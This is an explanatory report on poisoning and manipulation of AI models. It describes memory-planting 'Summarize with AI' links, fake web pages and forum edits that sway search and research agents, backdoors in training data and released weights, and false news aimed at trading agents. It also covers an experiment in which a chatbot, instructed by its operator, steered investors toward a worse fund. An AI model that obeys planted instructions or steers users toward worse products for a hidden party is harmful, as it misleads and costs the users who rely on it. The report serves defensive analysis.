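How many recommendations a link changes depends on how many people click it and how often the assistant stores the note, retrieves it for a later question, and changes its answer as a result. Microsoft reported none of these figures. It counted distinct prompts, regardless of how many people received each one.

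The count could also be too low, because it covers only links that appeared in email. Every case involved a real business, perhaps partly because the researchers searched for promotional links. That search would miss, for example, criminals who hide instructions inside documents.

Microsoft says the effect of the prompts varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in Copilot. A link that worked when a company published it may have stopped working a few weeks later.

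The worst harms in the report are hypothetical. In one scenario, a small business owner asks whether to invest the company's reserves in cryptocurrency, a poisoned assistant plays down the risk, and the business fails when the market crashes. In another, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a note planted in an assistant's memory. Microsoft then writes, "This isn't a thought experiment", because attempts to plant such notes are real, although the contract is hypothetical.

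Some later accounts omitted these distinctions. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* opens by retelling the finance chief's story as if it had happened. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) refers to more than 50 companies, although Microsoft found 50 prompts from 31 companies.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject, as the report includes ready-made searches for Defender for Office 365, a security product it sells. This is no reason to doubt the 50 prompts, but few outsiders have enough email data to repeat the count. Users can follow some of the report's advice without buying anything, for example by checking what their assistant has stored and deleting notes they don't recognise.

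### Whether this counts as poisoning

It is reasonable to object to calling this attack poisoning, because the link changes no training data or weights, and the model treats the stored note as ordinary input. On this view, the attack is delayed prompt injection. It is also much easier to undo than a poisoned recommender, because deleting the note removes it completely, while an operator who finds fake clicks has to delete them and retrain the model.

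The argument for calling this poisoning is that the error persists, as it does in other kinds of poisoning but not in evasion. A planted note can skew answers for months after the user has forgotten the link. MITRE's catalogue of attacks lists the technique as memory poisoning. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) also uses the term, and classifies such attacks partly by who writes the bad entry. The attacker may write it directly to the memory store, or the assistant may write it after reading something the attacker supplied, as happens with the buttons.

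The second argument is stronger if the target is the whole assistant, including its notes. "Memory poisoning" is then an accurate name, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the model has changed. The attack violates integrity because the note records a preference the user never expressed. But each click affects only one person's assistant, like the forged viewing histories on YouTube.

### How often a planted note changes an answer

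Pulipaka and colleagues measured the steps missing from Microsoft's count. They hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, financial transcripts and other documents, and gave the documents to six models with memory. They then started new conversations without the document. The table shows the results, in per cent, for tests in which the model itself decided what to save. It covers notes about the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's behaviour.

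| Model | Stored the note | Note retrieved for a related question | Retrieved note affected the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 |

For GPT-5.5, multiplying the rates for the three steps gives 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50 per cent. The researchers' own end-to-end estimates ranged from 41 to 74 per cent across the models, but were at most 1 per cent for questions unrelated to the note. This pattern would suit an advertiser, since a note praising a bank only has to work when the user asks about banking.

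These rates come from a stronger attack than the prompts Microsoft found. One language model generated wordings and another identified problems with those that failed, until they produced a template that worked across many documents. A cruder attack, which hid the instruction in a fake user review, got its note stored in 4.2 per cent of tests on GPT-5.5, none on Claude and 79 per cent on DeepSeek.

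The researchers put their instructions in a document, while a "Summarize with AI" button puts the company's words into the user's message. An assistant has more reason to follow instructions from its user than from a document, so simply worded instructions may succeed more often through a button, though the experiments didn't test this.

Whether an assistant stores planted instructions depends on its memory system as well as its model. When a separate program decided what to save, the share of notes stored for Claude fell from 64.2 to 13.6 per cent. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a comparison of five memory systems, Mem0 stored the poison in about 61 per cent of tests. It may have missed the rest because the language model it uses to extract facts from a conversation dropped some of the attacker's details. Poison optimised for the memory system raised the storage rate to 77 per cent.

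Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so these figures show that the method works on real products, but not how often a typical attempt would succeed. They also did not measure purchases. A language model judged whether each answer reflected the note, and only some of the notes concerned brands.

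### Web pages written to win recommendations

A company can also influence an assistant without using its memory, by changing the web pages the assistant reads before answering. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. Much of it is ordinary advertising. Changing a page that affects only the current answer isn't poisoning as the term is used here, although researchers often call it that.

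An assistant can favour some brands even when nobody has manipulated it. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, with one real brand and nine invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. This bias gives new companies a strong motive to tamper with assistants. It also means that a fair experiment has to compare an assistant's recommendations before and after manipulation.

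Success rates vary widely between tests of manipulated text. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) used altered text to promote home and kitchen products. Text written as reasoning or as a review put the promoted product first in 77 to 84 per cent of tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The fake reviews would be hard to filter out automatically, because they scored almost the same as normal text on a standard measure of predictability (31.9 compared with 30.8 on GPT-4o).

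Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found much lower success rates with newer models. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the top search results with fake pages. The overall success rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the difference from earlier results probably comes from the task, since an attack succeeded only if the assistant recommended a particular product or service that real search results gave it no reason to choose.

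| What the attacker planted | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the assistant | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A misleading search snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

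The models almost never followed hidden instructions, but fake evidence often changed their answers. Agreement between seemingly independent sources was especially effective on Gemini 3 Flash, where the success rate rose from 39 to 77 per cent as the number of different sources increased from one to three. Repeating the same source made little difference. The attack exploits the same weakness as a promoter's fake accounts, because the system treats sources controlled by one person as independent evidence.

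The success rates assume that the fake pages had already reached the search results, and getting them there is often the hard part. The researchers used the same GPT-5.4 family model both as one of the assistants tested and as the judge of the answers, though a different company's model agreed with its judgements in a sample check. In a separate test on add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every fake add-on but also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases without an attack.

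Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied research agents, which run many searches and write a report with sources. To get text into the search results, they added it to pages that assistants already used. The same Reddit threads and other public pages appeared for different questions on a topic, so an attacker could choose a page to alter without knowing what the user would ask.

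In one example, a 12-word addition to a Reddit result got an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin into a report as "highly recommended". Adding as few as 13 words to a single page got the target mentioned in 38 to 51 per cent of reports when the search returned the altered text. The search returned that text in 57 to 76 per cent of runs, so the overall rate would be roughly 20 to 40 per cent. These tests used three open research systems and simulated search results. Zhang and colleagues couldn't fully test OpenAI's and Google's commercial products without posting fake content on the live web.

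Few users would notice the manipulation. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a panel of 900 people in the US, tracked for a month, clicked on a cited source in only about 1 per cent of visits to pages with Google's AI summaries. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, but only about 12 per cent of the time. Checking sources would help against a fake page, but might not reveal a planted note, which isn't part of any page.

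### What Google and Microsoft did

Google reworded its spam policy on 15 May 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). The policy now lists attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search as spam, and Google may rank offending sites lower or remove them. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that the change clarified existing rules without adding new ones. According to ForkLog, Google had said in April that it was already detecting planted instructions, including ones meant to make an AI recommend a business.

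The change came after a BBC investigation into how misleading web content affects AI answers. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) describes the investigation. The test led Gemini to call a man named Germain the "world champion hot dog eater".

The policy covers responses in Google Search, so a button aimed at ChatGPT's or Copilot's memory seems to fall outside it. Microsoft says it protects Copilot by filtering known attack patterns, separating users' instructions from outside content, and letting users view and delete saved memories. Separation is probably least useful against the buttons, because the company's request arrives as the user's own instruction.

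Google released a spam update in June under the clarified policy, but *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) uses research by Zhang and colleagues to argue that manipulation is difficult to stop at the source. Google can demote a site that exists to deceive, but it can't sensibly demote all of Reddit because of one comment, so much of the work falls to the people who run each forum. Zhang and colleagues report that a forum on medical supplements changed its moderation after their findings became public, because its moderators recognised that they were already a target. In simulated tests on 460 questions about supplements, altering a single page led the research agents to recommend a fake compound 10 per cent of the time.

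## Financial advice from a poisoned or manipulated model

An attacker profits from manipulating a financial-advice model only if its recommendations change and customers follow them. Researchers have studied these two steps separately. Computer scientists have poisoned language models and fed false news to trading software, while economists have measured how people choose when a chatbot steers them towards a worse product. None of these studies reports a confirmed case of an outsider corrupting a financial-advice model that real customers were using. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since successful attacks rarely become public.

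### Poisoning the text a model learns from

An attacker could try to poison a language model's training text long before a financial firm turns the model into an adviser. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models usually train on more text, so corrupting them would require more poisoned text under this assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

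The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

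Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured how much less predictable the model's output became when they added the trigger. On their scale, a rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training for every size of model, but the attack failed with 100.

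The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the largest model's training text, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison for the attack to work. Another likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on billions of ordinary sentences doesn't counteract what the model learns from the poison.

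The result also held for a different backdoor. The researchers took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text.

Neither backdoor produced slanted advice. A customer would notice gibberish at once, and a fund promoter would gain nothing from it. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that later turns a raw language model into an assistant, and they leave unanswered whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents. The promoter of fund B therefore can't assume that 250 articles praising the fund would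 have a similar effect.

### From gibberish to a preferred brand

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether comments on public web pages could make a model favour one brand over its rival, an outcome closer to what a promoter would want.

They first estimated how many comments would reach a model. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. The researchers replaced comments in their own copies of these pages with poison. Of the planted comments, 71.9 per cent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters of an open training dataset. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

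0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who could pick out the ones that do would need only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). Both figures may be too low, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, where bot protection might have blocked their comments. The large AI companies may also collect and filter web pages differently.

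The researchers then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short passages favouring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They tested each model on new pairs of sentences, identical except that the two brand names were swapped. The table shows how often, in per cent, the smallest and largest models preferred the sentence that favoured the attacker's brand. The researchers put no poison in the instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of helpful answers.

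| Parameters | Poisoning rate | Raw model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | None | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| 65 million | 0.001% | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 73.9 | 63.9 |
| 1.3 billion | None | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 63.7 | 53.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 71.5 | 54.0 |

The poison clearly slanted the raw models, but instruction tuning removed most of the slant from the largest one. The remaining slant was two or three percentage points, or one to two answers in a test of 60, which could easily be chance. The smallest model kept more of the slant. Commercial assistants are much larger than any of these models and go through more training of this kind, so the results should discourage a promoter, although nobody can be sure the trend continues at that size.

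Graf and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, so they didn't directly test whether a fixed number of documents is enough. But their larger models were trained on more text, which allows a rough comparison. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01 per cent and a 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 per cent were trained on similar amounts of poison, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. Their preferences moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points before instruction tuning, despite the tenfold difference in rate. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues, though the difference in model size could also have affected the result.

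Other evidence suggests that the share of poisoned text does matter when the attacker wants to change a belief. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued training existing models on text that contained false answers to factual questions. The models preferred the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time when a tenth of the text was poisoned, and 27 to 33 per cent when half was. This may be because a false fact, unlike a made-up trigger, has to compete with true statements in the clean text. But beliefs about common, concrete facts shifted more than beliefs about specialised ones, although obscure facts should face less competition. It is therefore unclear whether a little-known fund would be an easier target than a famous one.

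### Customer conversations and ratings

A savings app might also fine-tune its assistant on its customers' data, which would let anyone with an account try to poison the model. How much control they had would depend on which data the app used. If the app trains the assistant to imitate its own best past answers, a customer's messages have only an indirect effect, because the customer doesn't write the answers.

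Ratings may be an easier target. Many developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the assistant to produce answers the reward model scores highly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on large models, describes how a small set of poisoned examples could teach a reward model to give the wrong score whenever a trigger phrase appears. The assistant would then learn the same fault. In the savings app, the promoter's fake accounts could give top marks to every answer that recommends fund B.

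None of these studies poisoned an adviser through customer data. The nearest evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests and its scores on standard tests barely changed, so a firm that relied on such tests would have approved it.

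In these experiments, the attacker wrote the model's answers as well as the questions. A customer can't normally do that, but a contractor hired to write training examples could. Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible route for an attack, but say the feasibility of this is less well studied. They also cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which as few as 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. This is closer to commercial sabotage, since the chosen phrase could be the name of a competitor's fund.

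### Weights from a download site

An attacker who publishes a trained model controls its training, so they can use as much poisoned data as they need without having to get it past a filter. *BadLingual* (2025) describes such an attack, in which the trigger is a language. A malicious provider poisons a dataset for speakers of that language, trains a model on it and releases the model publicly. The model gives the attacker's answers only to people who write in that language. Everyone else gets accurate answers, so most users have no reason to suspect anything.

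An attacker could corrupt an advice model this way by training a popular open model on sensible answers to financial questions, then adding questions in Polish whose answers recommend fund B. The attacker would check that the model still did well on standard tests and upload it under a name that appeals to financial firms. A firm that tested the model only in English would find it competent, but its Polish-speaking customers would get the bad recommendations.

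Financial firms also use language models for other tasks, such as judging whether a news story is good or bad for a company. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which treats weight-based backdoors as a separate category, gives the example of a model that judges a text's sentiment correctly until a trigger appears. Trading software that relied on such a model could treat a profit warning containing the trigger as good news.

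The attacker has to get a firm to choose the altered copy, which is difficult. A firm that uses a commercial model over the internet never downloads weights, and one that wants an open model can get it from the original publisher. The firm might also weaken the backdoor by fine-tuning the model, although hidden behaviours have survived fine-tuning in other research. The exposure of financial firms depends on how many use weights from publishers they don't know, and no reliable figure is available.

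### False news and trading agents

An attacker can make a model that looks up the news give bad financial advice by manipulating the news it reads, without changing its weights or training data. This isn't poisoning as defined earlier, but it requires much less of the attacker, and researchers have tested it on financial software. Most of them used trading agents, which turn prices and news into buy or sell orders, so successful attacks are easy to count.

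These agents are now used outside research. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the stockbroker Robinhood now lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed. False news could move markets even before such agents existed. Wang and Saxena cite a 2013 case in which hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 index lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

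Wang and Saxena built a simple agent on GPT-4o mini, a cheap model of the kind they expect small investors to use. The agent received prices, technical indicators and news for 15 US stocks. They added a short piece of attacker's text and recorded whether the agent changed its order. The agent never changed its order in 150 repeat runs without the added text.

| What the attacker added | Orders that changed |
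|---|---|
| A false fact, such as the arrest of the chief executive | 79.1% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claims that opinion has turned | 50.7% |
| Instructions to the agent (average of four kinds) | 13.8% |

Two false reports worked on all 15 stocks in every run. One said the chief executive had been arrested, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. When the researchers removed a sign of credibility, such as a named source or the word "breaking", an attack that had always worked never worked, even though the claim was the same. The agent apparently responded to the style of a news report, which an attacker can easily imitate.

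The fake indicators changed 91 per cent of the agent's orders when it would otherwise have held, but only 12 per cent when it was about to buy. They had no effect on the larger GPT-4o, although false facts changed 93 per cent of its orders. GPT-5, which is designed to reason before answering, did no better.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested a more elaborate system in which separate agents acted as analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager. It made daily decisions on Bitcoin and the shares of four technology and car companies over 61 trading days in early 2026. They replaced 10 per cent of the news articles with fabricated ones that favoured buying or selling, an attack they call data poisoning. The system switched to the attacker's choice on about 20 per cent of the days when it would have decided otherwise. In the tests that pushed it to buy,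 increasing the share of fake articles from 10 to 80 per cent raised this rate only from 19 to 31 per cent.

Several differences probably explain why these rates are so much lower than Wang and Saxena's. Na and colleagues counted a change only if it produced the decision the attacker wanted, while Wang and Saxena counted any change in the order. The fake articles also had to compete with nine times as many real ones, and several agents handled the information before the final decision. Wang and Saxena found that the arrangement of agents matters, with false information succeeding 9 per cent of the time when a central agent combined the others' reports, but 74 per cent when the agents debated as equals.

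The two studies' results also differ on hidden instructions. These rarely worked for Wang and Saxena, which matches the earlier tests on search assistants. In the system that Na and colleagues built, instructions hidden in social media posts succeeded on 27 per cent of days, slightly more often than fake news did, although the difference could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't assume that a trading system will ignore such instructions.

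A changed order doesn't necessarily lose money. Na and colleagues calculated what each changed decision would have done to a $100,000 portfolio. The typical successful fake-news attack had no effect on its value, and the average effect per attempt was a gain of $4. A sustained stream of false articles did more damage, lowering returns relative to holding the same assets by 3 to 12 percentage points over the three months, depending on how the agents were connected. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment by Rizvani and colleagues in which headlines altered with lookalike characters and hidden text for a single day cut a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 points.

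Deployed agents have already lost money. Na and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which someone allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make a cryptocurrency agent transfer 55.5 ether. They also cite a report of an agent that accidentally sent $442,000 to a person who had asked for money. The first case resembles theft by deception and the second an error, and neither involved an attacker slanting an agent's view of an investment.

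### How far customers follow a slanted chatbot

Customers can ignore an adviser, whereas a trading agent acts on its own conclusions. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment that measured how often people ignore advice. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 chose investments and the others played banks or human advisers.

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much to put into an index fund every time. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9 per cent of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3 per cent. Someone who invested x units per period ended up with

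(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index.

The growth is the same for both providers, so only the fees matter. For an investor who puts in 100 units, provider A leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 to grow and provider B leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so B is better. For an investor who puts in 40, the figures are 34.6 and 33.0, so A is better. B becomes the better choice above about 67 units. Each investor therefore has one right answer whatever the market does, but finding it takes some arithmetic.

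The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers instructed it to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random, and let it choose its own arguments. When they asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it was right in 99 per cent of 1,000 tests, so the wrong recommendations came from the instruction, not from poor arithmetic. Without advice, 64 per cent of investors chose the better provider. The table shows the percentage who did so with advice.

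| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Self-described professional on commission | 82.2 | 38.4 |

Compared with having no advice, the slanted chatbot led about 29 more people in every 100 to choose the worse provider. But an attacker would probably target a chatbot that was already giving good advice, so the fall from 87 to 34 per cent in the share choosing the better provider is a better estimate of an attack's effect. That estimate applies only if every customer gets the slanted version. If an attack reached only one customer in ten, the overall share would fall from 87 to about 82 per cent.

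Telling investors about a conflict of interest made no detectable difference. Those who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35 per cent still chose the better one, compared with 34 per cent of those whose chatbot had no stated owner. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a modest benefit is possible. The investors also didn't know which provider would earn the bank its bonus, and a fuller disclosure might have worked better. Disclosure would be even less useful after an attack by an outsider, because the firm wouldn't know there was anything to disclose.

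The human advisers received £2.50 if the investor picked the provider they were promoting. When lay advisers promoted the worse provider, 49 per cent of investors still chose the better one, so the chatbot was clearly more persuasive than they were. The comparison with professionals is much less certain, because only 200 investors received their advice and the difference between their 38 per cent and the chatbots' combined 35 per cent was not statistically significant.

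Bad advice also swayed investors who usually chose well on their own. Provider B was the better choice for those who put in at least 67 units, and 88 per cent of this group picked it without help. When a chatbot promoted provider A, the share fell to 48 per cent. This group had more financial knowledge on average. But Greubel and colleagues point out that some may have picked B because its final fee resembled the annual charge that investors usually look at, so the 88 per cent may overstate how many had worked out the answer.

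Investors also had little reason to check what the chatbot told them. At the experiment's exchange rate and the index's average growth, choosing the wrong provider cost an investor between almost nothing and about 9 pence, depending on the amount invested. Someone choosing a pension might compare the fees more carefully or ask someone else. But real products differ in more ways than these two did, which makes bad advice harder to recognise. The percentages are good evidence that people defer to a chatbot on a difficult comparison when little money is at stake, but they may not apply to large investments.

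The slant in this experiment came from the operator's own instructions, not from poisoning or a break-in, so the results measure the harm that slanted advice can do but can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is. The chatbot argued for the assigned provider throughout the conversation, which would be hard for a poisoning attack to match. Graf and colleagues' largest model showed only a slight preference for the attacker's brand after instruction tuning. An intruder who could edit the adviser's instructions would get a much stronger slant with a single sentence, and so would a firm that wanted to sell its own expensive funds.

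Customers might not reveal the problem by complaining. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction with the chatbot that had no stated owner was 4.08 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. An operator also can't detect manipulation just by looking for biased recommendations, because models that nobody has manipulated make them too. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found that they could generally give suitable advice. But Na and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour large technology companies.

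### What a wrong recommendation costs the firm

A firm that gives personal investment advice has a legal duty to recommend suitable products, so a corrupted model can put it in breach of the law, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong coffee grinder may lose a customer.

In the European Union, this duty comes from financial-services law, chiefly the MiFID II directive, not from the EU AI Act. As Greubel and colleagues explain, a chatbot that uses a customer's circumstances to recommend buying a particular fund is generally giving investment advice under the directive. The firm must then assess whether the fund suits the customer, consider whether an equivalent product would meet the same need, and act in the customer's best interests. Using software doesn't reduce these responsibilities. A chatbot that recommends only a provider, like the one in the experiment, may fall outside the definition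 of advice. Euronews (2025) reported that ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, has also stressed transparency, governance, auditability and human oversight when firms use AI for financial advice.

In the United States, the rules depend on the type of firm. Registered investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first. Stockbrokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to consider costs and reasonably available alternatives. Disclosure alone doesn't meet this standard. The Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products isn't in the customer's best interest. The worse provider in the experiment closely fits that description, since both providers offered the same index and differed only in their fees.

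Greubel and colleagues discuss firms that slant their own chatbots, not firms that are victims of an attack. A regulator might be more lenient with an attacked firm that had taken sensible precautions. But its customers would still hold unsuitable products that it had recommended, and it might have to compensate them.

Manipulated advice could be expensive because a single model may advise everyone who uses the app, whereas a biased human adviser harms only their own clients. If a poisoned adviser persuaded 10,000 customers to put £20,000 each into fund B, which charges half a percentage point more per year than an equivalent fund, each customer would lose about £100 a year. Few would notice that loss, but together they would lose £1 million a year. The financial-technology firm that feared inappropriate recommendations in 2020 could therefore have had good reason to worry even if it thought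 an attack unlikely.

The firm would also have to work out whom to compensate, which would require knowing when the corruption began, which conversations it affected and what an uncorrupted model would have recommended to each customer. If the firm had downloaded weights that were already poisoned, every recommendation since the model went into service would be in doubt. With a backdoor, only some would be wrong, and the firm couldn't tell which without knowing the trigger.

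## Later surveys of practitioners and the reasons they give

Since 2020, several research groups have asked practitioners about attacks on machine learning. Poisoning again came first when they asked about attacks on models, but practitioners mostly named data protection and ordinary computer security in response to an open question about security. A widely used expert ranking of risks for language models now places prompt injection and data leaks above poisoning.

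### Ratings from 139 practitioners

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people online, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists. The largest groups worked in healthcare (18 people) and IT security (15), and about seven worked in finance or insurance. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a software toolkit that tests models against attacks, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in the subject. Up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience.

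Respondents read a two-sentence description of each attack, without its name, and rated its relevance to their work on a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant". They then explained their rating in their own words. The survey included one invented attack to check whether people would rate anything as relevant. The table follows the order of the questions.

| Attack | Average rating | Replies explaining why it was relevant | Replies explaining why it wasn't |
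|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 69 | 51 |
| Evasion | 1.99 | 54 | 49 |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | not analysed | not analysed |
| Invented attack | 0.26 | not analysed | not analysed |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | 45 | 45 |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 45 | 40 |

Grosse and colleagues write in the main paper that this confirms the 2020 finding about poisoning. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they explain that they couldn't randomise the order of the attacks and assume that poisoning scored higher because respondents grew tired after the first questions. Apart from the invented attack, the averages do fall or stay level from each question to the next.

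Missing answers probably explain much of the gap. The averages include people who gave no rating, and the researchers must have counted at least some of them as negative numbers, because the invented attack's average and standard deviation (1.85) would otherwise be impossible. Suppose that a share q gave no rating and counted as −1, the value that seems to stand for a missing answer elsewhere in the appendix. If everyone else's ratings had an average of m and a standard deviation of s, the published average M and variance V would be

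M = (1 − q)m − q

V = (1 − q)s² + q(1 − q)(m + 1)².

With s at 0.9, a plausible spread for a four-point scale, the figures give a q of 9 per cent for poisoning and 27 per cent for membership inference, and an m of 2.7 for both. On these assumptions, people who rated both attacks found them equally relevant, and poisoning led only because more people answered the question about it. If missing ratings counted as −2 instead, poisoning would still lead by about 0.2, compared with the published 0.66.

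The written replies also suggest a small difference. Of those who gave a reason, 58 per cent called poisoning relevant and 50 per cent membership inference, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The combined figures are 55 per cent for attacks on integrity (poisoning and evasion) and 51 per cent for attacks on confidentiality (membership inference and model stealing), a lead about as narrow as in 2020.

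More than a third of the organisations interviewed in 2020 were cybersecurity firms. The later survey suggests that such a sample may exaggerate concern about attacks on models in general, rather than about poisoning in particular. People in IT security rated poisoning 3.0 on average, compared with 2.3 for everyone else, although the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). They also rated membership inference higher, at 2.6 compared with 1.6.

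### What people named without a list

Before describing any attacks, Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing security challenges in respondents' work with AI. They sorted the answers by topic, and one answer could count under several.

| Topic | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Data, including sensitive data (17) and data leaks (11) | 52 |
| Security problems not specific to machine learning | 35 |
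| Attacks on machine learning | 21 |
| Security within the organisation, such as convincing managers of a risk | 20 |
| Privacy, including compliance with the law | 16 |
| Other machine-learning problems, such as explaining a model's output | 10 |

In answers to the open question, poisoning had seven mentions, evasion three and model stealing one, while the other ten mentions of attacks on machine learning were less specific. Sensitive data, data leaks and privacy had 44 in total. Many answers were as short as "data security", so the researchers couldn't always tell whether the person meant leaks, poor data or tampering, but the order was still very different from that of the ratings. One respondent wrote that traditional cyberattacks also applied to AI and still seemed the most common, and that evasion and poisoning were less common.

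Poisoning was nevertheless the attack on machine learning that people named most often without prompting. This is some evidence that its first place in 2020 didn't depend entirely on the interviewers' list, although a count of seven to three could be due to chance.

### Three smaller studies

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues published interviews with 15 practitioners in 2022. According to *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), the participants considered ordinary security threats more relevant than attacks on models, and only some mentioned defences designed for machine learning. Some thought that protecting the model was somebody else's job. Two of the researchers behind the interviews also led the survey of 139 people, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

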